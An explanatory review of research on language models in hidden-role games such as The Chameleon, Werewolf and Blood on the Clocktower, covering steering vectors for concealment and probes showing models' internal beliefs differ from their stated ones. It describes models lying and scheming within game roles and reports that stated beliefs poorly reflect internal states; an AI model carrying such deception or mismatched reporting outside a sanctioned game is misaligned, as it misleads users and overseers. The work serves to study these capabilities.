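Two related games in *SocialGym* test the same restraint. In Spyfall, everyone except a spy knows a shared location, and the players question each other to identify the spy. Six models, five of them open-weight, named the location outright in 19% to 82% of their games on the informed side. *Multicultural Spyfall* (2026), a benchmark in several languages, found that 74.5% of the informed side's wins came from the spy guessing the location wrong, so keeping the location secret probably matters more there than identifying the spy. It ranked closed models above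 open ones and large models above small ones.

In Undercover, most players receive one word, a minority receive a similar one, and nobody is told which group they belong to. A minority player has to work out from the others' descriptions that its word is different, then stop describing it. Only GPT-5-mini did this. In one game, two of its players had "microscope" while the majority had "telescope". After someone mentioned an observatory, one of the two said it would take the object there to study distant objects in the sky, and the pair won. Minority players who switched were eliminated in the first round 19% of the time, compared with 37% for those who kept describing their own word.

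### Lying is a different skill

A werewolf who claims to be a villager is lying, whereas a non-chameleon only has to decide how much of the truth to reveal. A model could be good at one of these skills and bad at the other, so results from games of deception only partly apply to The Chameleon.

A comparison with outside tests by He and colleagues gives some evidence that winning hidden-role games and keeping a secret depend on different skills. Across their ten models, success in hidden-role games correlated strongly with general knowledge and reasoning (about 0.8) but only weakly with PrivacyLens (0.32), which tests whether a model recognises when sharing private information is inappropriate. The pattern was reversed for keeping the secret out of the clues in The Chameleon, which correlated at 0.76 with PrivacyLens and at most 0.51 with general knowledge. Ten models, several of them from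 the same family, are a small sample for correlations, but the reversal is large.

Win rates for deceptive roles are also hard to interpret because they depend heavily on the opponents. In Werewolf, GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of games against the other models but 37% against villagers played by copies of GPT-5-mini. When Gemma 3 12B played itself, its werewolves won 90% of games, probably more because its villagers were weak than because its werewolves were good at deception.

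Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two models that Karabag and colleagues steered, does badly at both skills in Secret Hitler. In this game, a liberal majority and a secret fascist minority elect governments, which then enact policies behind closed doors. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) compared language models with human games and with simple rule-based programs. Llama agreed with expert human votes 59.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the rule-based programs. Models in fascist roles failed to sustain their deception and often accidentally revealed hidden information. Their games were about 40% shorter than human ones.

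The best closed models of late 2026 play better. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, with each team made up of copies of one model. The game is a longer and more intricate relative of Werewolf, in which an evil team led by a Demon kills players at night and everyone votes on executions during the day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, rated about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which means it would win about 92% of games between them.

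In one game, an Astra Demon posed as the Investigator, a good character who learns who might be evil. One of its helpers privately suggested that the Demon accuse him, since his power would work even after his death. The village executed the helper, and a good player's special power then confirmed that he had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player at the table, and its side won. This matters for The Chameleon because the accusation was true. The evil team gave away a real secret because it had worked out what the village would infer, a judgement that models in the 2025 experiments failed to show.

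In another game, a helper played by Claude Opus 5.5 would become the new Demon if the current one died. She kept this secret and joined the players who wanted to execute him. She also persuaded the village, including the Saint, to execute the Saint next if the game continued after the Demon's execution. The Saint is a good player whose execution makes the evil team win.

Patel chose these highlights from hundreds of games, so they don't show how often such plans work. They also come from closed models. The leaders on Kaggle's Game Arena, a platform where models compete at games, are closed too. When Kaggle added Werewolf and poker to the chess already there, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash topped all the rankings, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. The rankings don't show whether any of the models can keep a secret.

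### Does the 2025 result still hold?

This holds for open-weight models in the tests so far, but most of those tests cover only models up to 2025. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a newer model, Qwen3.8 27B. Qwen3 4B, before any training on games, played six hidden-role games, including The Chameleon, against two larger open-weight models, Qwen3.8 27B and the older Gemma 3 27B. On the hidden side, it won 46% of its games against Gemma 3 but only 27% against Qwen3.8. On the majority side, it won 26% against Gemma 3 and 31% against Qwen3.8. Qwen3.8 is thus clearly stronger than Gemma 3 at finding the hidden players, but no stronger at hiding. Because these figures pool six games, they don't show whether Qwen3.8 gives better clues.

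The 2025 result is probably out of date for the leading closed models. A model that can plan the Investigator scheme should be able to recognize that "Whopper" gives away Burger King. But Patel's games do not measure clue-giving, and the most recent closed models tested on it directly are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in Avsian and Heck's benchmark, which used an unhelpful prompt. GPT-6 Astra beats Opus 4.6 nine times in ten at Clocktower, so Opus 4.6's leaks are a poor guide to what Astra would do with a secret word.

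## What did steering change in The Chameleon?

Karabag and colleagues used the hidden states of the two open-weight models in their study, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, to investigate why the clues reveal so much. They first looked in the hidden states for a signal of how revealing a clue is meant to be. Then they shifted the hidden states towards concealment during ordinary games and counted the results.

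### A direction for revealing

To find such a trace, the researchers prompted the same model to give clues with different degrees of openness. In 700 games, they kept the usual warnings about obvious and cryptic words in the prompt for each clue, but added a scale from 1 (very cryptic) to 10 (highly revealing) and a particular number for the player to aim for. They recorded the hidden states in the middle layers just before the model produced its clue.

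Principal component analysis treats each recorded state as a point in space. It finds the line along which the points are most spread out, then the line at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. Keeping the first two lines gives a two-dimensional plot that preserves as much of the variation as possible. The method does not use the instructed levels, yet in Karabag and colleagues' plot for Llama the levels line up along the first component. They call this component the information-revealing direction.

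The level dominated the spread even though the games also differed in category, secret word and earlier clues. But the level was the only thing the experimenters varied on purpose, and its number appeared two sentences before the end of the prompt, so the direction may partly reflect which number the model had just processed. Only an intervention can show that the direction affects which words the model chooses.

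Next they removed the instruction, let the models play normally and projected the new states onto the same line, where default play landed at about level 6. Karabag and colleagues conclude that the models fail through a "misperception of others' skills", meaning that they try to balance revealing and concealing, but the listeners can work out far more than the models intended.

The 6 could mean that the model's default state represents a moderate clue, or that it represents no particular level. Principal component analysis measures positions from the average of the data, and the levels from 1 to 10 average 5.5. A state with no information about the level would therefore fall near the middle of the line, unless removing the instruction also shifted the states along it for some other reason. Comparing clues from default games with clues from games at an instructed level of 6 would help to distinguish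 the two explanations.

### Building the steering vector

The vector itself came from very little data. Karabag and colleagues picked one category at random and four of its 16 words, and ran each of the four games with an instruction to play at level 3 and again at level 9. They subtracted the average hidden state at level 9, $\mu_9$, from the average at level 3, $\mu_3$, and scaled the difference to length one:

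$$v=\frac{\mu_3-\mu_9}{\lVert \mu_3-\mu_9\rVert}.$$

A positive steering strength pushes towards concealment. Karabag and colleagues added the vector at layer 40 in both models, and only while a non-chameleon was choosing its clue. They did not steer the chameleon or the voting. They found that the choice of category made no significant difference.

Llama's clues became properly concealing only at a steering strength of 16, which is surprisingly large given that a strength of 6 covers its whole range of instructed levels. If the ten levels are evenly spaced, each step takes about two thirds of a unit, so going from the default level of 6 down to level 1 should take a strength of a little over 3. A strength of 16 would go down 24 steps, to about minus 18, far below the lowest instructed level of 1.

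Steering that strongly has known risks. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) steered three small open-weight models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts and classified the results as too weak, successful or too strong. The useful range of strengths varied widely with the concept, prompt, model and steering method. Karabag and colleagues report games at only one strength for each model, so their table doesn't show whether a strength of 16 is within Llama's useful range or above it.

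The clues themselves give some idea. These are some of the examples they print for Llama:

| Secret word | Default clues | Steered clues |
|---|---|---|
| Burger King | Whopper, Bun, Patty | Sandwich, Fries, Vessel |
| Bronze Age | Copper, Tools, Mining | Tribes, Nomads, Migration |
| Pizza | Cheese, Italy, Oven | Herb, Mushroom, Yeast |
| Math | Calculator, Numbers, Equation | Puzzle, Code, Symbol |
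| Scarf | Neck, Wool, Knit | Fabric, Texture, Pattern |
| TV | Screen, Remote, Channel | Signal, Wave, Flicker |
| Radio | Broadcast, Transmitter, Signal | Wave, Signal, Vibration |

Some of these are good clues. "Puzzle", "Code" and "Symbol" all suit math, but a chameleon looking at the list of school subjects would also have to consider technology, Latin and chemistry. TV and radio are on the same list of inventions, and after steering they share two of their three clues, "Signal" and "Wave", so a chameleon who hears those two can't easily tell which is the secret word.

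Other steered clues fail in different ways. "Fabric", "Texture" and "Pattern" fit nearly every garment on the clothing card, so a player who knew only the category could have said any of them. "Tribes" and "Nomads" suggest the Stone Age, which is on the same list as the Bronze Age, so they might fool the chameleon but would also worry a teammate. "Vessel" has no obvious connection with Burger King, so a teammate would reasonably take it for the chameleon's clue. "Mushroom" and "Yeast" are each fairly vague, but little besides pizza fits both.

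### What happened in the games

Karabag and colleagues compared steering with two simpler changes. The first raised the temperature from zero to one, so the model drew its clue at random according to its own probabilities. The second added an instruction to play at level 1, the most cryptic setting on the scale. Each condition again had 100 games per opponent.

| Team | Wins against its own copy | Identification ratio | Second-chance win ratio | Wins against GPT-5 | Identification ratio | Second-chance win ratio |
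|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, default | 6% | 44% | 86% | 5% | 29% | 82% |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 4% | 33% | 88% | 0% | 21% | 100% |
| Llama, instructed | 7% | 22% | 68% | 3% | 19% | 84% |
| Llama, steered | 11% | 21% | 48% | 7% | 20% | 63% |
| Qwen3, default | 11% | 38% | 71% | 2% | 23% | 91% |
| Qwen3, temperature 1 | 10% | 36% | 71% | 4% | 26% | 84% |
| Qwen3, instructed | 13% | 40% | 68% | 2% | 24% | 91% |
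| Qwen3, steered | 18% | 41% | 56% | 3% | 25% | 88% |

Karabag and colleagues report that steering lowered the second-chance win ratio by 44% for Llama and 21% for Qwen3. These are relative changes, equivalent to falls of 38 and 15 percentage points, both measured against a copy of the same model.

The paper reports the ratios without error bars. Multiplying each ratio by the share of valid games, which the paper also reports, recovers the number of games behind it. The counts and significance tests below come from this reconstruction, not from the paper.

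| Team, against its own copy | Valid games | Chameleon identified | Chameleon then guessed the word | Team won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, default | 95 | 42 | 36 | 6 |
| Llama, instructed | 98 | 22 | 15 | 7 |
| Llama, steered | 100 | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen3, default | 100 | 38 | 27 | 11 |
| Qwen3, instructed | 99 | 40 | 27 | 13 |
| Qwen3, steered | 99 | 41 | 23 | 18 |

Steering made Llama's secret word harder to guess. If it had no effect, a fall from 36 correct guesses out of 42 to 10 out of 21 would occur in only about one in 400 such experiments. The size of the fall is much less certain because, with only 21 games, the true rate for steered clues could be anywhere between about 28% and 68%. The real fall may be larger than the measured one. Default Llama votes better than chance, so it probably catches mainly chameleons whose clues did not fit, and those chameleons have worked out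 the least about the secret.

But the steered team also caught half as many chameleons, 21 in 100 games against 42 in 95. Chance would produce a gap this large about once in 2,000 experiments, so the evidence for this harm is at least as strong as the evidence for the benefit. The two effects largely cancel. Steering raised the share of caught chameleons that failed to guess the word from 14% to 52%. If the team had still caught 44% of chameleons, it would have won 23% of its games, the same as a team that says nothing, but it won 11%. The unsteered team won 6 of 95 games and the steered team won 11 of 100, a difference that chance would produce roughly one time in four.

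When a team gives vaguer clues, its members find it harder to recognise each other. A chameleon who says "Cotton" after "Fabric" and "Texture" sounds as well informed as anyone, while a team member who says "Vessel" looks like the impostor.

A silent team would have an identification ratio of 25% and a second-chance win ratio of 6%, while steered Llama's were 21% and 48%. Its identification ratio was slightly worse than the silent team's, though 21 out of 100 is too close to a quarter to be a real difference. Its second-chance win ratio was far worse. The steered clues still revealed a good deal about the secret to the chameleon, and the team gained nothing from them because its votes were no better than random.

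The instruction to play at level 1 had already worsened Llama's voting in the same way. With that instruction, the team caught 22 chameleons in 98 games, almost exactly as many as with steering. So the loss of trust isn't specific to altering the hidden states, and seems to come with vaguer clues, whatever causes them.

Karabag and colleagues describe verbal instructions as "significantly less effective" than steering at making the models conceal. When Llama played against its own copy, 15 of 22 guesses were correct with the instruction and 10 of 21 with steering, a gap that chance would produce about one time in six. Adding the games against GPT-5 brings the counts to 31 of 41 and 22 of 40, a borderline difference. Steering probably does conceal more than this instruction, but the instruction is weak. It gives a number on a scale, straight after a warning that a cryptic clue will draw suspicion.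 A prompt that told the player to find a word fitting four or five items on the list might do much better.

Raising the temperature did not change how often the chameleon guessed the secret correctly, which stayed at 88% for Llama and 71% for Qwen3. A little randomness in the choice of clue therefore doesn't hide the secret. This rules out the simplest explanation of the steering result, that any disturbance to the model would have worked as well. It rules out little else, because a model at temperature one still gives its most likely clue most of the time.

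Qwen3's results look better. Steering reduced the chameleon's correct guesses from 27 out of 38 to 23 out of 41, and the team caught about as many chameleons as before. The team won 18 of 99 games, the best result of any team in these experiments. With so few games, its true win rate could be as high as the 23% of a silent team. But the fall in correct guesses and the rise in wins could both be due to chance, which would produce changes this large about one time in six.

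Steering made no measurable difference to how often Llama and Qwen3 won against a GPT-5 chameleon. Llama's wins went from 5 in 95 games to 7 in 94, and Qwen3's from 2 in 97 to 3 in 98. Karabag and colleagues used GPT-5 as the only opponent in their extended abstract because it won most often as the chameleon. GPT-5 guessed Qwen3's word 91% of the time before steering and 88% after, so the steered clues did not hide the word from GPT-5, even if they helped hide it from another copy of Qwen3. GPT-5 did worse with Llama's clues after steering, guessing correctly 12 times out of 19 instead of 23 out of 28, but these numbers are too small to be conclusive.

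### Do the models know how to conceal?

The best argument for Karabag and colleagues' view, that the models know how to conceal but act on it weakly, is that a vector made from only four words generalised so far. The words were all from one category, so the vector contained nothing about Machu Picchu or scarves. When Llama, steered with this vector, said "Mountain" and "Fog" for Machu Picchu, the vector made it conceal more, but the model itself must have supplied words that were vaguer than "Inca" and still true of the place.

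The models can also work out what a listener will infer. When Llama played the chameleon against a copy of itself, it named the secret in 36 of the 42 games in which it was voted out. The same model can therefore tell, as the chameleon, that "Whopper" means Burger King. A non-chameleon that made this inference before speaking would be unlikely to give that clue. This fits well with the paper's hypothesis that the models misjudge their listeners, since the model can make the inference when asked but does not use it by default when choosing a clue.

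Sobotka and colleagues provide some independent support for such a gap. They found that in simple repeated games, the models' hidden states held better information about the opponent than the models used in choosing their moves. Their follow-up does not test the information-revealing direction. In The Chameleon, it steered models towards believing that the secret word was a different one, and over 200 games this moved their play in the expected direction no more often than chance. They attribute this to having had to build the vector from the model's embeddings of the words rather than from a trained probe. They also say that they use steering to test whether a belief affects a move, and do not propose it as a way to improve play.

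The competing interpretation is that the vector works but has little to do with strategy. Any model that can write vaguely on request must somehow represent the difference between vague and specific wording, and steering along that difference will make its wording vaguer whether or not it is playing a game. The chameleon then guesses the secret word less often because the clues reveal less.

Language models do have internal directions of this sort. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2026) studied how models represent concreteness, the degree to which a word stands for something perceptible, in smaller relatives of Llama and Qwen3 and in two other models. Much as Karabag and colleagues did, Ghosh and Jiang computed differences between average hidden states, using about 2,200 sentences with highly concrete nouns and 2,100 with abstract ones. In the later layers,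 a single direction largely captured concreteness. Adding that direction to the hidden states made the models' rewrites of sentences more literal or more figurative. The rewriting task involved no opponent or secret, and the models received no further training.

Concreteness can't fully explain the change in The Chameleon, though. It fits the change from "Neck" to "Texture", but mushrooms and fries are as concrete as buns. A direction from specific to general words would fit more of the examples, but Ghosh and Jiang did not look for one. Their work does show that a model can have a steerable direction for a broad property of wording that has nothing to do with strategy.

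The rival reading, that steering only makes words vaguer, also explains Llama's votes. Vaguer words should give less information to both teammates and the chameleon, and both of Llama's ratios fell. If steering had brought out a skill at concealing, the chameleon should have guessed worse while teammates still recognised each other.

To test whether steering only made the players vaguer, we can compare them with a hypothetical team that tosses a coin before each game to decide whether its members all play as usual or all say nothing informative. For Llama, such a team would catch the chameleon in about 35% of games and win about 15%. Steered Llama caught it in 21% and won 11%. The difference in wins could easily be chance, but the difference in catches probably isn't, so there is no sign that steering Llama worked better than tossing the coin.

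The same comparison works for the utility and leakage scores in Avsian and Heck's benchmark. A synonym for the category, which is the closest clue there to saying nothing, scores 31 out of 100 for utility and 8 for leakage. Human participants scored 91 and 34, so players can withhold a lot from the chameleon and still be useful to their ally.

Avsian and Heck tried a two-step prompt on three models. The model writes a message about the secret word, then a second message based on the first, which is one association further from the word. For Gemma 3 27B, this reduced leakage from 59 to 26 and utility from 92 to 63. Mixing Gemma's ordinary messages with category synonyms to reach the same leakage would have left utility at only about 54. Qwen3 235B, a larger relative of the model that Karabag and colleagues steered, also did better than its mixture, with a utility of 77 instead of 70. However,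 GPT-5.4 leaked more with the two-step prompt than without it.

Two open-weight models became vaguer but also somewhat more selective when a prompt gave them a procedure to follow. This is better evidence of an unused skill at concealing than anything in Llama's steered games, and it did not require editing the hidden states. The effect was still modest, since Gemma's combined score rose only from 35 to 41.

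The two readings of the steering experiment differ mainly on Qwen3. Its coin-tossing team would catch about 32% of chameleons and win 17% of games. Steered Qwen3 won about as often (18%) but caught 41% of chameleons, as expected if its clues had become harder for the chameleon to use while teammates could still recognise them. If that pattern is real, Karabag and colleagues are right about at least one of their two models, although the clues would still have to work against a stronger chameleon than another Qwen3. Confirming a rise in wins from 11% to 18% would take around 400 games in each condition, four times as many as they ran.

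## Do models know things about a game that their moves do not use?

Karabag and colleagues suspected that the models they tested understood more about The Chameleon than their clues showed. In the 2026 follow-up, Sobotka and colleagues looked for such a gap directly by comparing the internal beliefs, verbal beliefs and moves of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in games with a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card. The models' hidden states usually held a better estimate of that fact than the models gave in words, and the models made poor use of it when choosing moves.

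### Five hidden facts in three games

Most of the evidence comes from repeated two-action games. Two players choose A or B at the same time, and each player's payoff, in points, depends on both choices. Sobotka and colleagues drew the payoffs at random between 0 and 10 and gave the opponent a random fixed strategy, such as playing A 70% of the time. The model saw the payoffs and up to 30 earlier rounds, then chose its next move. A program generated both players' moves in those earlier rounds, so the history did not depend on how well the model had played.

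The hidden fact in these games is the opponent's strategy. In a version with no history, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the hidden fact is instead the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

Generalized Kuhn Poker is a simplified poker game for three players. Each player gets one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20 and bets in up to three rounds, and the highest card wins. The hidden fact is another player's card. In The Chameleon, the hidden fact is the secret word for the chameleon and the chameleon's identity for everyone else.

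The researchers used records of 4,000 two-action games, 2,000 poker games and 1,168 games of The Chameleon. To measure internal beliefs, they trained linear probes on 65% of the games, used another 15% to choose settings such as which layer to read, and tested the probes on the rest. To measure verbal beliefs, they gave the model the same game text followed by a question, such as which card Player 0 most likely had, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. When the question was about an opponent's strategy, the model wrote out the probabilities itself.

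The models' internal beliefs were more accurate than their verbal ones in four of the five tasks. Their stated Nash equilibria were particularly bad, worse than a simple baseline that ignores the game.

The exception was the secret word. Each of the 1,168 words was the secret in only one game, so an ordinary probe would have had no other examples of it to learn from. The researchers had to use a cruder method based on the model's embeddings, the vectors it uses to represent words. The verbal question was also easy for these models, since a caught chameleon has to answer it anyway and usually gets it right.

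### Beliefs that need several steps

The internal beliefs got worse when the models had to combine pieces of information. Sobotka and colleagues told the model that its opponent was one of two types and varied how hard it was to tell them apart. In the easiest version, the prompt gave each type's strategy. One type might play A 28% of the time and the other 63%, so the model only had to compare these figures with the history. In the second version, each type's strategy also depended on whether the round was red or blue. The third gave only the two types' payoffs, so the model had to work out how each type would play before comparing that with the history.

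With two steps, the probes identified the type less than 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With three steps, accuracy either fell further or stayed about the same, and was sometimes close to guessing. This is a limitation because the probes could read the opponent's strategy and the equilibrium of a game separately, and the third version combines them.

A linear probe might fail because the information is still there but in a nonlinear form. The researchers therefore tried a small neural network as the probe, but its accuracy fell in the same way, as did the accuracy of the models' verbal answers.

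### Beliefs that drift

A player who keeps watching the same opponent should also keep revising its belief. Bayes' rule gives the right size for each revision. Let $O_t$ be the odds on the first type against the second after round $t$, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the first and second types would make the move that the opponent has just made. Then

$$\log O_t-\log O_{t-1}=\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

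The left side is the change in the log-odds between the types, and the right side is the strength of the new evidence. Suppose the first type plays A 28% of the time, the second plays A 63% of the time, and the model starts out giving both types equal probability. If the opponent plays A, the evidence is $\log(0.28/0.63)\approx-0.81$, so the odds on the first type fall from 1 to 0.44 and its probability falls from 50% to 31%. If the opponent then plays B, the evidence is $\log(0.72/0.37)\approx0.67$, which raises the probability to 46%. A model that changed its log-odds by only half the correct amount after the opponent played A would stop at 40%.

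For each round, Sobotka and colleagues computed both sides of this equation over many games and correlated them. The correlation, which they call the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, is 1 if a model's revisions are always proportional to the evidence. It would be 1 even if every revision were half the proper size, so they also measured the slope of the line relating the two sides.

Early on, the internal beliefs behaved much more like Bayesian beliefs than the verbal beliefs did, and their slope was close to 1 in the two-action games. But their coefficient fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the two-action games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Their slope also fell, which means the models were reacting too little to new evidence.

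The numbers may overstate the harm this drift does. Going from 98% to 99% certainty takes about the same change in log-odds as going from 50% to 67%. Late in a game, a model that already knows its opponent's type can ignore evidence of that strength with almost no harm to its play, but it will score badly for coherence. The benchmark is also less objective in poker and The Chameleon. Nobody knows the true probability that a player with a 14 would bet, so the researchers used the model's own probability of betting if it held that card.

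In round 15 of the two-action games, a probe quickly learned to recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's hidden states, but needed far more training to recover the moves in between. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end and misbehaving in the middle.

### Did the model work it out, or did the probe?

A probe might recover a fact that the model never computed. The history is in the prompt, and if the hidden states contain a copy of it, the probe could compute the fact from that copy. Sobotka and colleagues tested for this by training a similar linear predictor on the raw history and payoffs instead of on Llama's hidden states.

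For the opponent's strategy, this predictor did almost as well as the probe, as expected, since a count of past moves gives a good estimate. For the Nash equilibrium and the opponent's type, it did no better than chance, while the probe did much better. No weighted sum of the raw numbers gives those answers, so Llama must have done some of the computation.

A second check measured how much training a probe needs. It treats the list of opponents' types as a message to someone who already has the hidden states from each game. If the receiver ignores the hidden states, each type takes one bit to send. If the receiver trains a probe on the types received so far and uses it to predict the next ones, later types take fewer bits. A probe that needs many examples barely shortens the message, because most of the types have already been sent at one bit each before it becomes useful. At the best layer,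 this method shortened the message by a factor of 1.85 for Llama (about 0.54 bits per type), 1.82 for Qwen3 (about 0.55) and only 1.20 for gpt-oss (about 0.83). The type is easy to read from the two larger models but much less so from gpt-oss.

The results also held for other versions of the models and other wordings of the games. Full-precision versions of Qwen3 gave similar results to the quantized ones. In the base versions of the 8B and 14B Qwen3 models, which Alibaba had not yet trained to follow instructions, internal beliefs were still more accurate than verbal ones in most cases, so instruction training is not the main cause of the gap. The abstract setting is not the main cause either, because the gap remained when the two-action games became decisions by a chief executive and The Chameleon became a search for a spy among four financial analysts, though the smaller models did worse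 on some tasks.

However, comparing the probes with the models' own answers is not quite fair, because the probes were trained for the task and the models were not. The probe for an opponent's strategy learned from 2,600 games labelled with the correct answers. In The Chameleon, a probe could learn from about 760 games how a chameleon played by Llama tends to give itself away. A person with that much feedback would also vote better, so practice may explain part of the gap.

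Other studies disagree about how far to trust what models report. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, found a similar gap outside games, when models judged what a user's request requires. But *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially for highly capable models.

### What the beliefs are worth

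To find out whether better use of the decoded beliefs would earn more points, Sobotka and colleagues replaced the model's choice with a calculation. It takes the opponent's strategy from the probe and picks the best response, the action with the highest expected payoff against that strategy. Here is a set of payoffs from one of their prompts:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
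| Model plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Model plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

If the opponent plays A with probability $q$, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{A: } 3.7q+9.1(1-q),\qquad \text{B: } 8.5q+4.2(1-q).$$

The expected payoffs of A and B are equal at $q\approx0.505$, so B is the better choice if the opponent plays A more than about half the time. Suppose the opponent plays A 70% of the time and the probe gives 60%. B is still the choice based on the probe's estimate, and it earns 7.21 on average, compared with 5.32 for A and 6.27 for tossing a coin. The probe's error doesn't change the choice here because 60% and 70% are both above the threshold.

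Playing the best response to the decoded belief would have beaten the models' own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have captured 96.2% of the achievable gain, while Llama's own moves covered only 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal play. In the example above, a player who covered 34.4% of that distance would choose B 67% of the time.

The 95% is weaker evidence than the other two figures. The researchers compared the calculation with the model's probabilities for A and B, so a model that put 99% on the right action would still count as beaten. The figure therefore mainly reflects how often the decoded belief picks the right action, which is not very hard. When the four payoffs are random and independent, in half of all games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In another example from the prompts, B's payoffs are 9.6 and 7.9 and A's are 4.2 and 4.4, so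 any belief about the opponent leads to B, the right answer. Someone who spotted these cases and guessed in the rest would pick the right action 75% of the time.

Consider a player who takes an action if it is better whatever the opponent does, and tosses a coin if there is no such action. With payoffs and strategies drawn as in these games, this player covers about 62% of the distance from random to optimal play. Llama covered only 34.4%, so it almost certainly often missed moves that need no belief about the opponent. A good part of the shortfall, which Sobotka and colleagues call a belief-action gap, must be a more basic failure to compare payoffs.

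### Why the moves fall short

Part of that failure is a bias toward the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but the probability it gave B when B was the best response was much lower and varied widely. The bias toward A remained when the prompt listed the actions in the opposite order.

A rough calculation suggests that the bias matters a lot. Covering 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal play means giving the better action a probability of about 0.67 on average. If Llama gives A a probability of 0.9 whenever A is better, it must give B only about 0.44 when B is better. If it gave the better action 0.9 every time, it would cover 80% of the distance.

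The bias may also hide some skill. Llama gives A a much higher probability when A is the right choice than when it is the wrong one, so it must take the payoffs into account to some extent. Asking for each move twice, the second time with the letters swapped, and averaging the answers would remove much of the bias and show how good the remaining judgement is.

Sobotka and colleagues next tested whether changing a model's internal beliefs changes its moves. They used the trained probe's weights as a steering vector to push the hidden states towards a different belief about the opponent, then checked whether the model's play moved closer to how it plays when that belief is true. In the two-action games this happened in about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. For gpt-oss in poker it happened in only about 50%, and steering beliefs about the secret word in The Chameleon did no better.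 So the decoded beliefs have some influence on play, but not much.

Steering could also have had a weak effect because the researchers pushed in the wrong direction. The model may base its moves on a richer representation, spread over many directions, of which the probe has found only one part. Sobotka and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that the gap would remain even if this explained it. Every component of the model starts by applying a linear map to the hidden states, so it can easily read anything a linear probe can. If the model relies on a less accurate representation, it is still failing to use good information it has. They add that the payoff comparison involved no steering, so it doesn't depend on which direction is right.

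This is a good reply to the objection that the information is not really there, but it is weaker evidence on whether the model could use it. Sobotka and colleagues describe the remaining step as a single comparison of expected payoffs, which is trivial for a program. But a model has to multiply and add several decimals before it writes anything, and the experiments do not show that these models can do this reliably.

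The researchers also took the belief from the probe and stated it in the prompt. This changed the models' moves a good deal and reduced the bias toward A, but it didn't reliably raise payoffs. If the models chose well and only lacked access to their beliefs, stating the belief should have helped, so the result suggests that access isn't the only problem.

In Llama, the opponent's type becomes much easier to read around layer 30, and the model's own next move becomes more predictable between layers 35 and 40. The type remains readable in the later layers, so the information is still present when the model's move is determined.

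### The same gap in other games

The models' stated beliefs are also a poor guide to their moves. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters in five small games, including two kinds of poker and a dice game with bluffing. At each decision they asked the model for a move and, separately, for its belief about the opponent's hidden state, then checked how often the move was a best response to that belief. Where moves varied with the state of the game, the rate was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen2.5 14B, 17 points above for Mistral Nemo, and 4 points below for OLMo 2.

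On average, the models' stated beliefs were further from the correct ones than the beliefs of a player who never learned anything from the opponent's moves. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which good play has to vary, the model's move never varied with the state. Kingston and colleagues warn that, of their two prompts, only the one about beliefs assumed an opponent who could not be exploited. Some of the mismatch may come from that difference.

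Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, had four open-weight models play 144 two-action games once each, with all payoffs in view. In all four models, probes could read from the hidden states which action the model's own payoffs favoured. Because this signal may be stronger in games where the right choice is obvious, the researchers controlled for that. The signal then still helped to predict the choice in only one model, Qwen2.5-Instruct, and only by about five percentage points for a typical difference in signal strength.

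Their probes did no better than chance at identifying which action the opponent's payoffs favoured. That is a bad sign for strategic skill, which depends on seeing the game from the opponent's side. Sobotka and colleagues' probes did recover the opponent's strategy, but in most of their games the history of play showed it directly.

A model with information about an equilibrium likewise may not play it. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models play 48 random games with neutral names for the actions. Qwen2.5 72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games. Llama 3 70B, the predecessor of the Llama in Sobotka and colleagues' study, did so in none. An earlier version of the paper reported that the equilibrium action could be read from Llama 3 8B's hidden states, but the researchers withdrew that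 claim after finding that the result came from mixing data from two versions of their code.

### Is the best response a latent skill?

Sobotka and colleagues' results support one part of the claim that open-weight models have latent strategic skills. Playing well against an unknown opponent requires an estimate of what the opponent will do, and the models' hidden states often contain a good one. But a model has a latent skill only if it can do every step itself, and in the payoff comparison an outside calculation supplied the best response. The comparison shows only that Llama plus a short program would play well. The program might estimate the opponent's strategy nearly as well without Llama, by counting the moves in the history.

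Another of the paper's experiments gives better evidence that the models can choose well. The researchers again used the opponents with two possible types, stated the payoffs in every version, and counted how often the models chose the best response to the true type. The rate fell from the first version to the second, as the accuracy of the beliefs had. In the third version, where the type was hardest to read from the hidden states, the rate rose to 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen3.

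So these models can find the best response in some games without outside help, but it is unclear why they do it there and not elsewhere. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may go straight from the history and the payoffs to a move, without working out the type, or that the additional strategies stated in the easier versions distract them. If either is right, a good move does not always come from a good internal belief, and a probe that finds no such belief does not rule out competent play.

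In The Chameleon, these findings apply mostly to voting. A vote is nearly the same as a stated belief about who the chameleon is, and the probes identified the chameleon better than the models did when asked. Llama and Qwen3 might therefore be able to vote better than they do, unless the probes did better only because of their training.

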